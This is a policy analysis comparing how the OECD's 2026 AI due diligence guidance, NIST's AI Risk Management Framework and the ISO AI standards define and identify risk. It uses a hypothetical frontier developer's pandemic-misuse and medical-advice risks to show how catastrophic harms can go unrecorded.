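# Responsible-business due diligence, AI risk frameworks and the treatment of catastrophic risk

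## What due diligence, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 each mean by risk

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can draw on several voluntary documents about managing the harm it may do. Three of them come from separate traditions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, starts from business and human rights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, starts from engineering and information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, starts from corporate management and auditing. In February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (the OECD AI Guidance), which links its process to the NIST and ISO documents. The three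 bodies define "risk" differently, and the definition a company adopts affects whose losses it records.

### Due diligence for responsible business conduct

The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean an ongoing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm it is involved in, unlike the check a buyer makes before a takeover. The process is based on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the MNE Guidelines), last revised in 2023. Responsible business conduct is the OECD's term for what governments recommend that companies do to avoid harming people, the environment and society. The recommendations are not binding on companies, but each adhering country has a National Contact Point that promotes them and handles grievances. They apply to small and domestic firms as well as multinationals, and due diligence under them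 covers human rights, employment, the environment, bribery, consumer interests and disclosure (OECD, 2018).

The human rights part follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company meets its responsibility partly through due diligence: it assesses its actual and potential effects on human rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and communicates them. The OECD adopted this approach when it revised the MNE Guidelines, also in 2011, and, according to *Human Rights Due Diligence* in the Teaching Business and Human Rights Handbook, extended it to labour, the environment, corruption and consumer protection. Both texts cover harm that a company causes,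 harm that it contributes to, and harm linked to its products through a supplier, customer or other business partner.

In 2018 the OECD set the process out for all sectors in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct (the 2018 RBC Guidance). It has six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
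3. Cease, prevent and mitigate adverse impacts.
4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

An adverse impact is harm to people, the environment or society. The OECD expects companies to run several of its numbered due diligence steps at once and to use the results of one step in another.

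The MNE Guidelines use "risk" to mean "the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society", as the OECD explains in a box near the front of its 2018 text. The OECD calls this approach outward-facing and observes that for many enterprises, risk primarily means risk to the enterprise's own finances, market position, operations or reputation. The OECD's wording is slightly loose, because just above the box it equates risks with the potential adverse impacts themselves rather than their likelihood. In practice, a company can list the potential impacts and then ask how likely each one is. Under either wording, a company's own losses fall outside the definition, although the OECD adds, as an inducement, that due diligence may protect the company's reputation and reduce its costs.

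### NIST's four functions

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use. The framework centres on four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each is a short description of something that should be in place.

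Govern covers policies, training, an inventory of AI systems and clear executive responsibility across the whole organisation, and it runs through the other three functions. In Map, the company works out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it may affect, and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, beneficial or harmful. By the end of Map, it should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure, it tests the system before release and regularly afterwards, and records any risk that it will not or cannot measure. In Manage, it ranks the risks, decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept those it deems high priority, and documents the risks that remain.

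NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then begin with Map, but it does not present the functions as a checklist or a fixed order. It is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The framework's definition of risk mentions none of these subjects.

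NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, whether good or bad. Where the consequences are bad, risk is a function of the magnitude of the harm and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST adapted the general wording from an ISO standard and the wording on harm from a US government circular on managing information. It recognises harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. A company that follows NIST therefore counts harm to outsiders, as the OECD asks, and may also count harm to itself.

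### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 31000

ISO publishes two relevant documents that are easy to confuse because both deal with risk. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that it published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its work in some field. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause numbers and core terms as ISO's earlier management system standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company can add it to the system it already has.

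The standard consists largely of requirements. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must then set AI objectives, assess its risks, and choose controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check. It must also give written reasons for leaving out any of the standard's reference controls. Audits and corrections follow. An outside auditor can check a company against these requirements, and the British standards body BSI, in *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes the result as a certifiable framework. Europe's standards committee, CEN, approved the ISO text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026.

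A certificate shows that a company runs an AI management system. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because under ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Designated managers then approve whatever risk remains after treatment.

ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), is older, shorter (16 pages) and broader, covering any kind of risk in any organisation. It gives only guidance, so a company cannot obtain a certificate for it. Most corporate risk managers would recognise the process it describes. An organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, treats them, then monitors and records. ISO/IEC 42001 follows much the same sequence for AI and takes its definition of a control from ISO 31000.

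ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, for better or worse. ISO states that the purpose of risk management is to create and protect value.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", leaving out the words "on objectives" that appear in ISO 31000. The shorter wording comes from the common vocabulary of ISO's management-system standards. According to a note reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, another document added "on objectives" to that shared definition to match ISO 31000. ISO comments that the shorter definition suits any sector, and that each organisation should first adopt a view of risk that fits its context, which may be a definition from the field where it will use the AI. The standard still connects risk to objectives, because the required risk assessment has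 to identify risks that "aid or prevent" achieving the company's AI objectives.

| Document | What risk is | Who or what is affected | Does a gain count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNE Guidelines | Likelihood of adverse impacts that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to | People, the environment and society | No |
| NIST AI RMF | Probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences | Individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet | Yes |
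| ISO 31000 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation's objectives | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | The organisation, individuals and societies | Yes |

The OECD chose the MNE Guidelines' definition of risk for its AI Guidance because that definition covers harm arising through business relationships along the value chain. Other frameworks tend to concentrate on an organisation's own operations and products.

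### One model, two risks

Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, offers one of them to the public as a chat assistant and to other businesses as a component. Two of this hypothetical company's risks will serve as test cases.

Risk A is that the model helps someone cause a pandemic. A person with some laboratory training, but without the skill to make a dangerous pathogen, questions the model for weeks, gets past steps where they would otherwise have failed, and releases the pathogen. The developer's staff think this very unlikely in any given year. If it happened, a very large number of people would die, many of them in places where nobody uses the product, and nothing could reverse the harm.

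Risk B is that the model gives harmful medical advice. For example, someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday, and the model confidently gives a wrong answer. Because many people ask it health questions, this is almost certain to happen repeatedly. The harm is limited because it falls on one person at a time, pharmacists and doctors catch some of the errors, and the developer can correct the model once it hears of them.

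A team working from the MNE Guidelines would describe both risks by the people they could harm and leave out any losses to the developer. It would record Risk A as a potential adverse impact on the life and health of the general population, and would have to ask how the developer is involved when a customer releases the pathogen. Risk B belongs under consumer interests and health. It would soon stop being a risk in the OECD's sense, because once a patient is harmed by following the advice, the impact is actual. The OECD then expects the developer to stop causing or contributing to the harm and to help put it right.

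Under ISO 31000 the team would begin with the company's objectives, for example winning hospital customers and raising capital. Risk B is then a threat to sales and a possible source of lawsuits, but the same uncertainty includes a potential benefit, since the advice might turn out better than expected and attract customers. Risk A would destroy the company. Because a company can lose no more than everything it has, an outbreak that killed thousands and a pandemic that killed millions would be equally bad for these objectives, and so would a large enough accounting fraud.

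That follows from the objectives as much as from the definition. ISO 31000 allows objectives of many kinds and leaves the choice to the company. A developer that included "nobody uses our model to cause mass harm" among its objectives would have to record the pandemic as a failure in itself.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives the developer less discretion. When the developer analyses its risks, it must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must also have a process for a separate AI system impact assessment, which covers only effects on people and societies, including those from foreseeable misuse. The file on this model would therefore hold a risk assessment that relates both risks to the company's AI objectives, and an impact assessment much closer to the OECD team's notes.

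A team using the NIST AI RMF would record the probability of each risk and the magnitude of its harm. Risk A gets a very low probability and an enormous magnitude, and Risk B the reverse. The team would also record benefits. The knowledge of biology behind Risk A might speed up work on vaccines, and some of the people who ask the model about their medicines have no doctor to ask. The team would get little help weighing these benefits against the harm, because methods for such trade-offs were, as NIST wrote in 2023, still developing. Weighing a low probability against an enormous magnitude is a separate difficulty, and the OECD has its own rule for it where human rights are at stake.

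### The risk register

Most large companies record notes like these in a risk register, a list (often just a spreadsheet) with one row for each risk. A typical row lists the risk and its cause, ratings for likelihood and impact, the manager who owns the risk, the company's chosen response, the risk that remains after the response, and the next review date. NIST does not use the term "risk register" in its four functions, but its subcategories call for most of the contents. Likelihood and magnitude fall under Map, and priority, response and remaining risk fall under Manage.

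Organisations use the register to compare risks. Departments propose entries, a risk team puts them into a common form and sorts them, and a committee of senior managers reviews the list every few months. Money and attention go to the risks near the top. The board of directors usually sees only a short extract. Each risk's owner must report whether the response is working, and the rating rises or falls accordingly.

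NIST advises companies to make AI risk management part of their enterprise risk management, and to treat AI risks together with others such as cybersecurity and privacy, because this gives a more integrated result and saves effort. The OECD similarly wants due diligence to be an integral part of a company's decision-making and risk management. Companies that follow the OECD's advice would therefore track risks to outsiders with a tool built mostly to track risks to themselves.

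There is a good case for doing so, because a risk with a row in the register has an owner and a claim on the budget, and managers who would never open a human rights assessment do read the register. It should work well for Risk B. Complaints and incident reports arrive all the time, so the owner can see whether a correction to the model has reduced them and update the rating. Risk A might sit in the same list beside a data centre fire or the loss of a key supplier, but its owner would have no incidents to report from one quarter to the next. The row would look the same whether the safeguards were working or nobody had yet tried to get past them.

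## How the OECD joined its due diligence to AI risk frameworks

At the end of 2023, a company managing AI risk might already have been using NIST's four functions, ISO's clauses or one of several national guides, which used different terms for much the same work. The OECD chose to connect its six due diligence steps to these documents instead of creating a competing framework. The OECD AI Guidance needed the agreement of the digital policy and investment committees and was not finished until February 2026.

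### Two committees and one text

The Digital Policy Committee oversees the OECD's work on AI, including its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the AI Principles. The principles, which governments adopted in 2019, describe trustworthy AI as, among other things, fair, transparent, robust, safe and accountable. The Investment Committee has a working party on responsible business conduct, the subject of the MNE Guidelines.

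The OECD began by comparing AI risk frameworks. Its 2023 report *Advancing accountability in AI* sets out the high-level steps that several of them share. A company defines the scope and context of a system, assesses the risks, treats them, and monitors the outcome. The OECD calls this sequence its Interoperability Framework. NIST calls defining the scope "map" and the OECD's due diligence term is "identify", but the activity is broadly the same.

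In June 2023 governments revised the MNE Guidelines, which now call on companies to carry out due diligence on harm related to science, technology and innovation. OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, had campaigned for such expectations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported its view that the revision was positive overall, despite some compromises. When the OECD revised the AI Principles in May 2024, ministers instructed the Digital Policy Committee to write practical guidance on applying them. The two committees then oversaw a single project to help companies implement both texts.

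According to the OECD, an expert group of over 100 representatives of governments, companies, workers and civil society did the groundwork for its AI due diligence guidance. OECD Watch, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), Business at OECD (BIAC) and a civil society council on the information society gave feedback. The committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it on 19 February, during the India AI Impact Summit. The launch post on the OECD's AI site, *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026), describes it as the first internationally agreed, government-backed due diligence guidance for responsible AI. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU support the guidance.

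### Legal weight

That support does not bind any company, but any person or organisation can bring a case under the MNE Guidelines to a National Contact Point against a company that ignores the due diligence framework. The contact point offers mediation or conciliation, must issue a final statement, and may recommend changes. The OECD expects contact points to find the AI guidance useful when they decide such cases.

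The guidance is less closely tied to binding law. Some legislation now refers to the MNE Guidelines or borrows from them, and the OECD thinks its guidance may help companies understand those laws, but it warns them not to rely on the text as "a blueprint for compliance". The MNE Guidelines put domestic law first, and their recommendations may go beyond it. A developer could therefore follow all six steps and still breach the EU's AI Act, or comply with the Act and fall short of what the Guidelines recommend.

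### The tables

The OECD opens each step with a table it calls a roadmap of related provisions in existing frameworks. The table for Step 1, on policies and management systems, has 18 rows. Four cover laws: the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Seven cover voluntary guides and frameworks from governments or groups of governments, including NIST's, and four cover technical standards. The remaining three cover the UN Guiding Principles, a Council of Europe convention with its method for assessing effects on human rights, and the G7's Hiroshima Process code for developers of advanced AI.

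Each row has the name of a framework on the left and a list of clauses, articles or functions on the right. These are the entries for the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 at the first three steps:

| OECD step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policies and management systems | Govern | Clauses 4 to 10 in general; Annex A.2 (AI policies) and A.5.2 (AI impact assessment) in detail |
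| 2. Identify and assess adverse impacts | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 | Clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4; Annex A.5 (impacts of AI systems) |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Map 1; Manage 1 to 4 | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 (risk treatment); Annex A.5 and A.7 (data) |

The entries vary a lot in precision. The Step 1 entry for ISO/IEC 42001 cites Clauses 4 to 10, which contain all the requirements in the standard's main body, so it mostly shows that the whole management system is relevant. The Step 2 and Step 3 entries are more useful because they point directly to the clauses on assessing and treating risk. Singapore's Step 1 entry refers to items 1.1.1 to 9.6.3 of its testing framework, while South Korea's refers to one article.

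The OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework", since the scope and nature of what other documents expect may vary. The NIST entry for Step 2 omits Measure, the function under which a company tests its system, although the OECD's glossary matches "assess" with NIST's measuring. The entry for Step 3 omits it too. A company that read only the listed provisions could finish assessing adverse impacts without reading the part of NIST's framework on how to test for them.

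### One row in use

If the frontier developer with the chat assistant already follows the NIST AI RMF, its compliance officer may want to know how much of the OECD's Step 1 that work covers. The NIST row contains only the word "Govern". Govern has 19 subcategories, and the OECD gives 28 practical examples of what a company might do under Step 1, so the officer has to compare the two lists line by line.

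Some items match almost word for word because the OECD drew many of its examples from the frameworks in its tables. For example, the OECD and NIST both call for a way to phase out AI systems safely without increasing risk or reducing the organisation's trustworthiness, so a developer that already has such a procedure can reuse it. Other items match less closely. NIST calls for policies that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset", whereas the OECD recommends a critical thinking mindset and omits "safety-first".

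Other OECD examples go further than Govern. The OECD suggests writing or updating policies with the active participation of workers and trade unions, and giving smaller customers the resources to carry out their own due diligence. The officer would add both to the to-do list.

After perhaps a few days' work, the officer has a set of existing documents that also serve as evidence of due diligence, and a list of gaps. A company that operates in several countries then doesn't have to repeat the exercise for each framework. The OECD has supplied only the starting references, so the officer decides what counts as a match. Neither the pandemic (Risk A) nor the bad medical advice (Risk B) has come up yet, because Step 1 deals with how the company organises itself.

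### The glossary

The OECD also provides a glossary for companies that work across frameworks. Most entries describe how the OECD uses a term, how others use it, and which meaning the guidance adopts. According to the entry on due diligence, for instance, other frameworks usually call similar processes "risk management".

The OECD concludes that most of the terms it compares mean nearly the same thing. It treats monitoring and tracking as generally equivalent, and finds that "assess", "measure" and "evaluate" differ slightly in scope. It also lets "assess" include risks to the company itself, even though the MNE Guidelines define risk by harm to others. A company could reasonably use the glossary to defend a single assessment that mixes risks to itself with risks to others.

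The OECD and NIST frameworks match least closely on how to treat risk. The OECD describes NIST's Manage function as generally consistent with its own recommendations, and notes in the same entry that NIST's possible responses include transferring and accepting a risk. Under the OECD's process, a company ceases, prevents or mitigates harm, which does not include transferring or accepting a risk. If a developer bought insurance against lawsuits over a pandemic, it would transfer some of its possible losses to an insurer, but the people exposed to the pathogen would be in the same danger as before.

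### Suppliers, developers and users

The OECD addresses the guidance to companies of any sector along the whole AI value chain, and sorts them by what they do:

- **Suppliers of inputs (Group 1)** provide data, code, computing power, hardware or money. Banks, venture capital funds and other investors belong here.
- **Developers and deployers (Group 2)** plan, build, test, release or operate AI systems. A company that modifies an existing model and releases it again may also belong here.
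- **Users (Group 3)** rely on AI systems in their operations, products or services, whether or not they are technology companies.

The fund that finances the hypothetical developer and the cloud company that rents it computing power are suppliers, and a hospital that uses its model is a user. The OECD's groups can overlap, so a cloud company that also trains its own models belongs to two of them. Publishing a model as open-source software counts as deploying it, whatever the distribution channel. The groups include hardware makers but not raw-material mining or component manufacturing, which other OECD guidance covers.

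The OECD and the EU mean different things by deploying an AI system. Under the OECD's AI Principles, it means making the system available for use. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a hospital. The same company can therefore be a deployer in one of its compliance files and a user in another.

Covering investors is one of the guidance's more ambitious features. Investors cannot test a model, but when their own checks flag a developer as high-risk, the OECD recommends that they ask what risks the developer has found and what it plans to do about them. Most of the practical examples, though, concern developers and deployers. Users have more latitude, so a retailer whose AI tools pose no significant risk may focus on unrelated problems, such as working conditions at its clothing suppliers.

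The OECD bases what it expects of small companies on their size, their involvement in the harm and how severe the harm is. It encourages them to share the costs through industry initiatives. Severity could matter for AI because a young company with few staff might release a model capable of serious harm.

### No list of risks

Under the OECD guidance, each company identifies its own priorities from its circumstances, using other frameworks as a source of ideas, instead of working through an OECD list of AI risks. The OECD calls this a "risk-agnostic approach" and adopted it so that the guidance would "remain evergreen", because views about AI risk are still changing and future research can fill in the detail.

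Leaving out a list has some merit. A list from early 2023 would probably have given little space to AI agents that act on their own, and companies tend to treat a published list as complete. A text without a list may also have been easier for governments to agree on. The United States is one of the OECD members that support the guidance, and the White House had already told NIST to cut several subjects from its framework. The OECD does not give ease of agreement as a reason, so the connection is speculative.

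The drawback is that nothing obliges a company to consider any particular harm. Complaints will bring Risk B to the developer's attention, but the company has to think of Risk A for itself. The guidance does offer a prompt in its box of high-risk uses, drawn from the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima Process code, which includes uses that lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the OECD presents these as examples that other frameworks have identified as potentially high-risk, and does not tell the developer to assess them all.

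### What the OECD says it adds

The OECD says a company that meaningfully implements the other frameworks will already meet many of the OECD's due diligence expectations. It says existing frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remediation less comprehensively, and it claims to add the most in these areas.

The OECD uses "engagement" to mean a two-way, good-faith exchange with the people a system may affect or their representatives. The company should give them complete information and hear from them before it makes major decisions. Remediation means helping to put right harm that the company has caused or contributed to. Both ideas suit Risk B well, because someone who took the wrong medicine on a chatbot's advice is an identifiable person with a claim. With Risk A, potentially everyone is a stakeholder, so it is much less obvious whom the developer should consult.

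### Reception

The bodies that represent workers and civil society at the OECD were both disappointed with the guidance, for much the same reason. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, published on the day of the launch, argues that unions could have used recommendations on specific risks to compare company practice with OECD standards. TUAC considers the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" without them. It also objects that the OECD limits engagement to information and consultation and leaves out collective bargaining.

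Some of TUAC's criticisms are overstated. It complains that the guidance does not mention the risks workplace AI poses to workers, and that it ignores the use of AI against freedom of association. Yet one of the OECD's worked scenarios concerns a company that monitors warehouse staff with AI and uses the results to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. Another concerns data labellers whose mental health suffers from the images they review. The OECD also suggests a plan that lets stakeholders monitor due diligence. TUAC's main point still holds, because the scenarios illustrate how a company can be involved in harm but do not set out what it should do about workplace surveillance or data labelling in general.

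OECD Watch was more positive. It called the guidance a useful resource that covers aspects missing from many parallel laws and standards, and recommended that civil society groups cite it in complaints. Its first criticism, which TUAC also made, was that the OECD does not list the human rights, labour, environmental and competition harms of AI or explain them with examples. It also wanted a clear warning about governments as users, particularly repressive ones.

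OECD Watch's third criticism is that the OECD should have spelled out where other standards and laws fall short, especially on engagement and remedy. The tables were the natural place to do this, for example in a third column listing what each framework lacks. In the current tables, a row with a good match looks much like a row with a poor one. The OECD may have left out such a column because it would have meant publicly grading its own members' laws.

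Neither organisation mentions catastrophic risk in its response. Both want the OECD to name harms that are already happening or easy to foresee, and a list that included everything they asked for might still have omitted the pandemic.

Advisers to companies have been more favourable. Tom Whittaker, in *OECD publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, considers the guidance useful to more than the multinationals the OECD designed it for, because it gives examples of practical risk management and helps readers navigate other frameworks. Bradley (2026), in *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD’s New Guidance*, presents it as a common starting point for multinationals that face different rules in the EU, the United States and China. Both value the guidance for collecting and organising material that was already available, a quality that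 TUAC dismisses.

There is less academic comment on the guidance. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a post by master's student Petterson on a Portuguese law school's business and human rights blog, recommends the guidance to any company and repeats both sets of criticisms without taking a side. It calls the guidance the only government-backed framework that looks at the entire AI value chain, but cites the OECD's launch post, in which the OECD claims only that the guidance is the first of its type to be internationally agreed.

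### The online tool

The OECD plans to supplement the text with an online navigation tool, which Abelson and Bijelic promised "later this year", with updates on new frameworks and use cases. According to Australia's National Contact Point, the tool would launch in mid-2026 and help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks with the guidance. Printed tables go out of date whenever a government amends a law or NIST revises its framework, and an online version would solve this problem.

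It is unclear whether the online tool has been released. The programme for the OECD's forum in Paris at the end of June, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the MNE Guidelines, included the launch of a Policy Navigator, a collection of examples for governments that want to promote responsible business conduct. Altiorem's *OECD Due Diligence Policy Mapping Tool* describes another OECD product, which compares due diligence legislation with the six steps and is not specific to AI. In early September the OECD's page on technology and responsible business conduct described the AI guidance but did not mention an online tool.

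It is therefore unclear how the tool will handle severe risks, because that depends on which use cases the OECD picks. OECD Watch expects online models that apply the guidance to specific risks and groups of users, and intends to press for the leading ones. A model on biological misuse could give the developer in the example a worked case of the six steps applied to a harm that has never happened, which the printed text lacks. For now, the developer's compliance officer has the box of high-risk uses and the references in the tables.

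## How a risk gets onto the list

A company can only rank, treat or monitor a risk it has identified. The OECD covers identification in Step 2, NIST in its Map function, and ISO in two assessments, one of risks and one of impacts. None of them has a separate procedure for identifying catastrophic risks, so the pandemic (Risk A) and the bad medical advice (Risk B) have to be identified through the same processes.

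### Scoping under Step 2.1

The OECD divides Step 2 into broad scoping and a closer assessment of the risks that look most significant. A developer starts with an up-to-date registry of its AI systems, so it has to decide what counts as one system. The hypothetical developer sells a chat assistant and a component for other businesses, and both run on the same model. Risk B varies between the two products because their users ask different questions, whereas Risk A depends on what the model can explain. If the registry has one row per product, each product team may assume that the other has dealt with the pandemic risk, and a model still in training may have no row at all.

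Next the developer gathers information through desk research and consultation. The OECD suggests using internal sources: incident monitoring, oversight bodies and channels for staff to report concerns. Its suggested external sources include public incident databases, court cases, grievance mechanisms, regulators, national human rights institutions, trade unions, civil society groups, and affected and at-risk communities.

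Many of these sources, such as court cases and grievance mechanisms, depend on somebody having already suffered harm. They would produce plenty of material on Risk B within weeks of launch, and before launch the developer could read about the mistakes of other companies' chatbots. Searching the same sources for Risk A might turn up nothing. Regulators and civil society groups can warn about a harm that has never happened, but only if the developer thinks to ask the right ones.

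The OECD also lists seven kinds of information to look for. They include the type of customer, the political situation where the system will operate, working conditions in data labelling, and whether systems that are harmless alone could cause harm together. Another is the system's competence, and the OECD's example is a system that performs important tasks badly. Risk B fits that example well, but the harm in Risk A would come from a model that explains laboratory work too well.

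### What a company should foresee

Risk A qualifies under the last of the seven, which covers "known or reasonably foreseeable" circumstances that may lead to harm, including foreseeable misuse. This test does not require a previous case, and a harm can be foreseeable without being likely, as a house fire is.

The OECD does not explain who must be able to foresee a risk for it to count, or how hard a company should look for risks. This hardly matters for biological weapons, because the OECD names them in its text and a developer could not credibly claim that nobody saw the danger. It matters more for harms that only a few specialists discuss.

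The OECD's table of factors for ranking risks also makes the test less clear. It puts likelihood, probability and foreseeability in a single column, and both examples in that column rely on reports of past events. One is "numerous reports" of bad actors misusing similar systems, and the other is 20% of a chatbot's users reporting violent content. A team that relied on this column might conclude that a harm nobody has reported is not foreseeable, which would undo much of the benefit of the wider wording in Step 2.1.

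### The escalation questionnaire

A company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to examine each one in depth. The OECD suggests that such a company use a questionnaire for every new system, then carry out deeper due diligence on any that show signs of high risk.

The OECD does not provide the questions, and the results depend on them. Suppose a software company builds a homework helper on the hypothetical developer's model. If the questionnaire asks what the product is for, the team will write "education" and truthfully report no connection with pathogens. The underlying model could still answer the same questions about pathogens as the chat assistant. To find the risk, the company would have to ask what someone could do by misusing the product, and it may not know because the developer tested the model.

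The questionnaire is also for new systems, so an update that improves an existing model's biology capabilities might not trigger it. The OECD recommends reviewing the scoping regularly and after significant changes, such as a new country, a new AI system or product, a restructuring, new business relationships or new laws. Its examples do not include a more capable version of an existing model, though a careful company would treat one as a new system.

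### The box of high-risk uses

The box of high-risk uses in Step 2.1, numbered Box 2.1, has eight examples:

- uses that pose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- critical infrastructure, such as transport
- education and vocational training
- mental health advice and companionship
- hiring and the management of workers
- access to essential services, such as healthcare and credit
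- law enforcement and the administration of justice
- migration, asylum and border control.

Risk A therefore has a place at the top of the OECD's examples. Risk B does not quite fit them, because the box covers mental health advice and access to healthcare but not ordinary medical advice. The OECD's choice is a good one, since Risk A needs an example to get onto the list and Risk B will get there anyway.

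The OECD organises the box by use. This works for a tool that screens job applicants, because the risk follows from a company's decision to use it for hiring. It works less well for biological weapons, because nobody sells a chat assistant for that purpose and the danger comes from what the model can do for the rare user who wants it. This makes the OECD's entry awkward. It describes "uses" but gives as an example the ways in which AI can lower barriers to entry, which is an effect of a model's capabilities. A compliance officer who went through the box asking "do we offer this?" would answer no to the first entry and move on.

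The box's eight examples do not include loss of human control over an AI system, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Loss of control would be hard to fit into a list of uses because it is not a purpose for which customers use a system. The OECD could still have based an entry on the Hiroshima Process code, one of the box's two sources. The entry on weapons comes from that code, which also names offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, but the box includes neither.

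The OECD suggests safeguards that suit the risk of losing control of an AI system. Its examples for Step 3 include state-of-the-art alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue what people intend, and ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. They also include training a smaller model when a company is not confident that it can train a safe one at the planned scale. But a company chooses its Step 3 safeguards for the risks it found in Step 2, so a developer that had not already thought of losing control would have little reason to connect these measures with that risk.

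### Four words

The terms "catastrophic", "existential" and "loss of control" do not appear in the foreword, executive summary, two chapters, glossary or notes of the OECD's AI guidance.

"Systemic" occurs once in the guidance, in the table of related provisions for Step 2, where the OECD describes Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act, on obligations for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. "Systemically" also occurs once, in a box on ending business relationships, where it concerns a company's long-term strategy for responding to adverse impacts. A reader looking for catastrophes could misread the OECD's comment that in extreme cases "recovery may not be possible", which is about whether a company can put a suspended AI system back into service.

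A text can cover a subject without using its usual name. The pandemic is an adverse impact, and the OECD's terms for severity (scale, scope and irremediable character) describe it accurately. Leaving out the usual words also fits the OECD's decision not to list risks, but it makes the document harder to use. A compliance officer who searches it for "catastrophic" will find no instructions, and one who searches for "systemic" will find a reference to EU law.

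### NIST's Map function

NIST gave catastrophic risk more space in its early drafting. The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) gave long-term, improbable, systemic and high-impact effects as its example of why AI risks are hard to evaluate. It recommended an emphasis on the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects" and on the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. While NIST was still drafting, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote a supplement on such risks, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*.

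According to the executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), AI risks, like those of other technologies, can be "high- or low-probability", and they also vary in how long they last, how widely they spread and how much harm they do. NIST reserves the word "catastrophic" for a passage on when to stop development. The sentence on probability makes clear that a company should not leave a risk off its list merely because it is unlikely, but it includes no instruction to look for unlikely risks.

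NIST also changed the purpose of Map. In 2021 it wanted companies to use this function to list risks and to have a process for adding any they had missed. In version 1.0, companies use Map mainly to establish a system's context, and NIST expects the risks to emerge from this work, with help from a diverse team and people outside the company.

Risk B is easy to find from the context, because the developer knows that members of the public use the chat assistant and ask it about their health. One subcategory also calls for documenting the system's knowledge limits, and medicine is an obvious field in which to test them. The developer then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of the harm based on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback or "other data".

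Identifying Risk A takes more imagination. NIST asks companies to identify known and foreseeable harm from a system's intended use, and to anticipate the risks of uses they did not intend. The pandemic belongs in the second group, which NIST does not limit to what is foreseeable, so its wording is slightly broader than the OECD's. Estimating the likelihood is difficult because there have been no past pandemics of this kind and there are no incident reports, so the team must rely on "other data", such as expert judgement or test results.

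Under NIST's Measure function, the developer can record Risk A as a risk that it cannot measure. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. The blank likelihood cell therefore does not mean zero, although a spreadsheet that multiplies the columns may well treat it as zero.

A developer first decides whether to go ahead at the end of Map, when it may not yet have tested whether the model helps with pathogens, because most testing comes under Measure. NIST expects companies to return to Map as a system's capabilities and risks change, so test results can still add a risk to the list. A developer that goes through the functions only once before launch may make its first decision without those results.

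### ISO's two assessments

A risk can get onto the list in two ways under ISO/IEC 42001. One is the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2, which is tied to the company's AI objectives. Wrong medical advice threatens almost any objective about quality or customers, so Risk B will usually qualify, but Risk A may not.

The other is the AI system impact assessment under clause 6.1.4. It covers foreseeable misuse, so the developer should record Risk A here whatever its objectives are. The developer must then consider the results in its risk assessment, so Risk A may still enter the register if it was left out at first.

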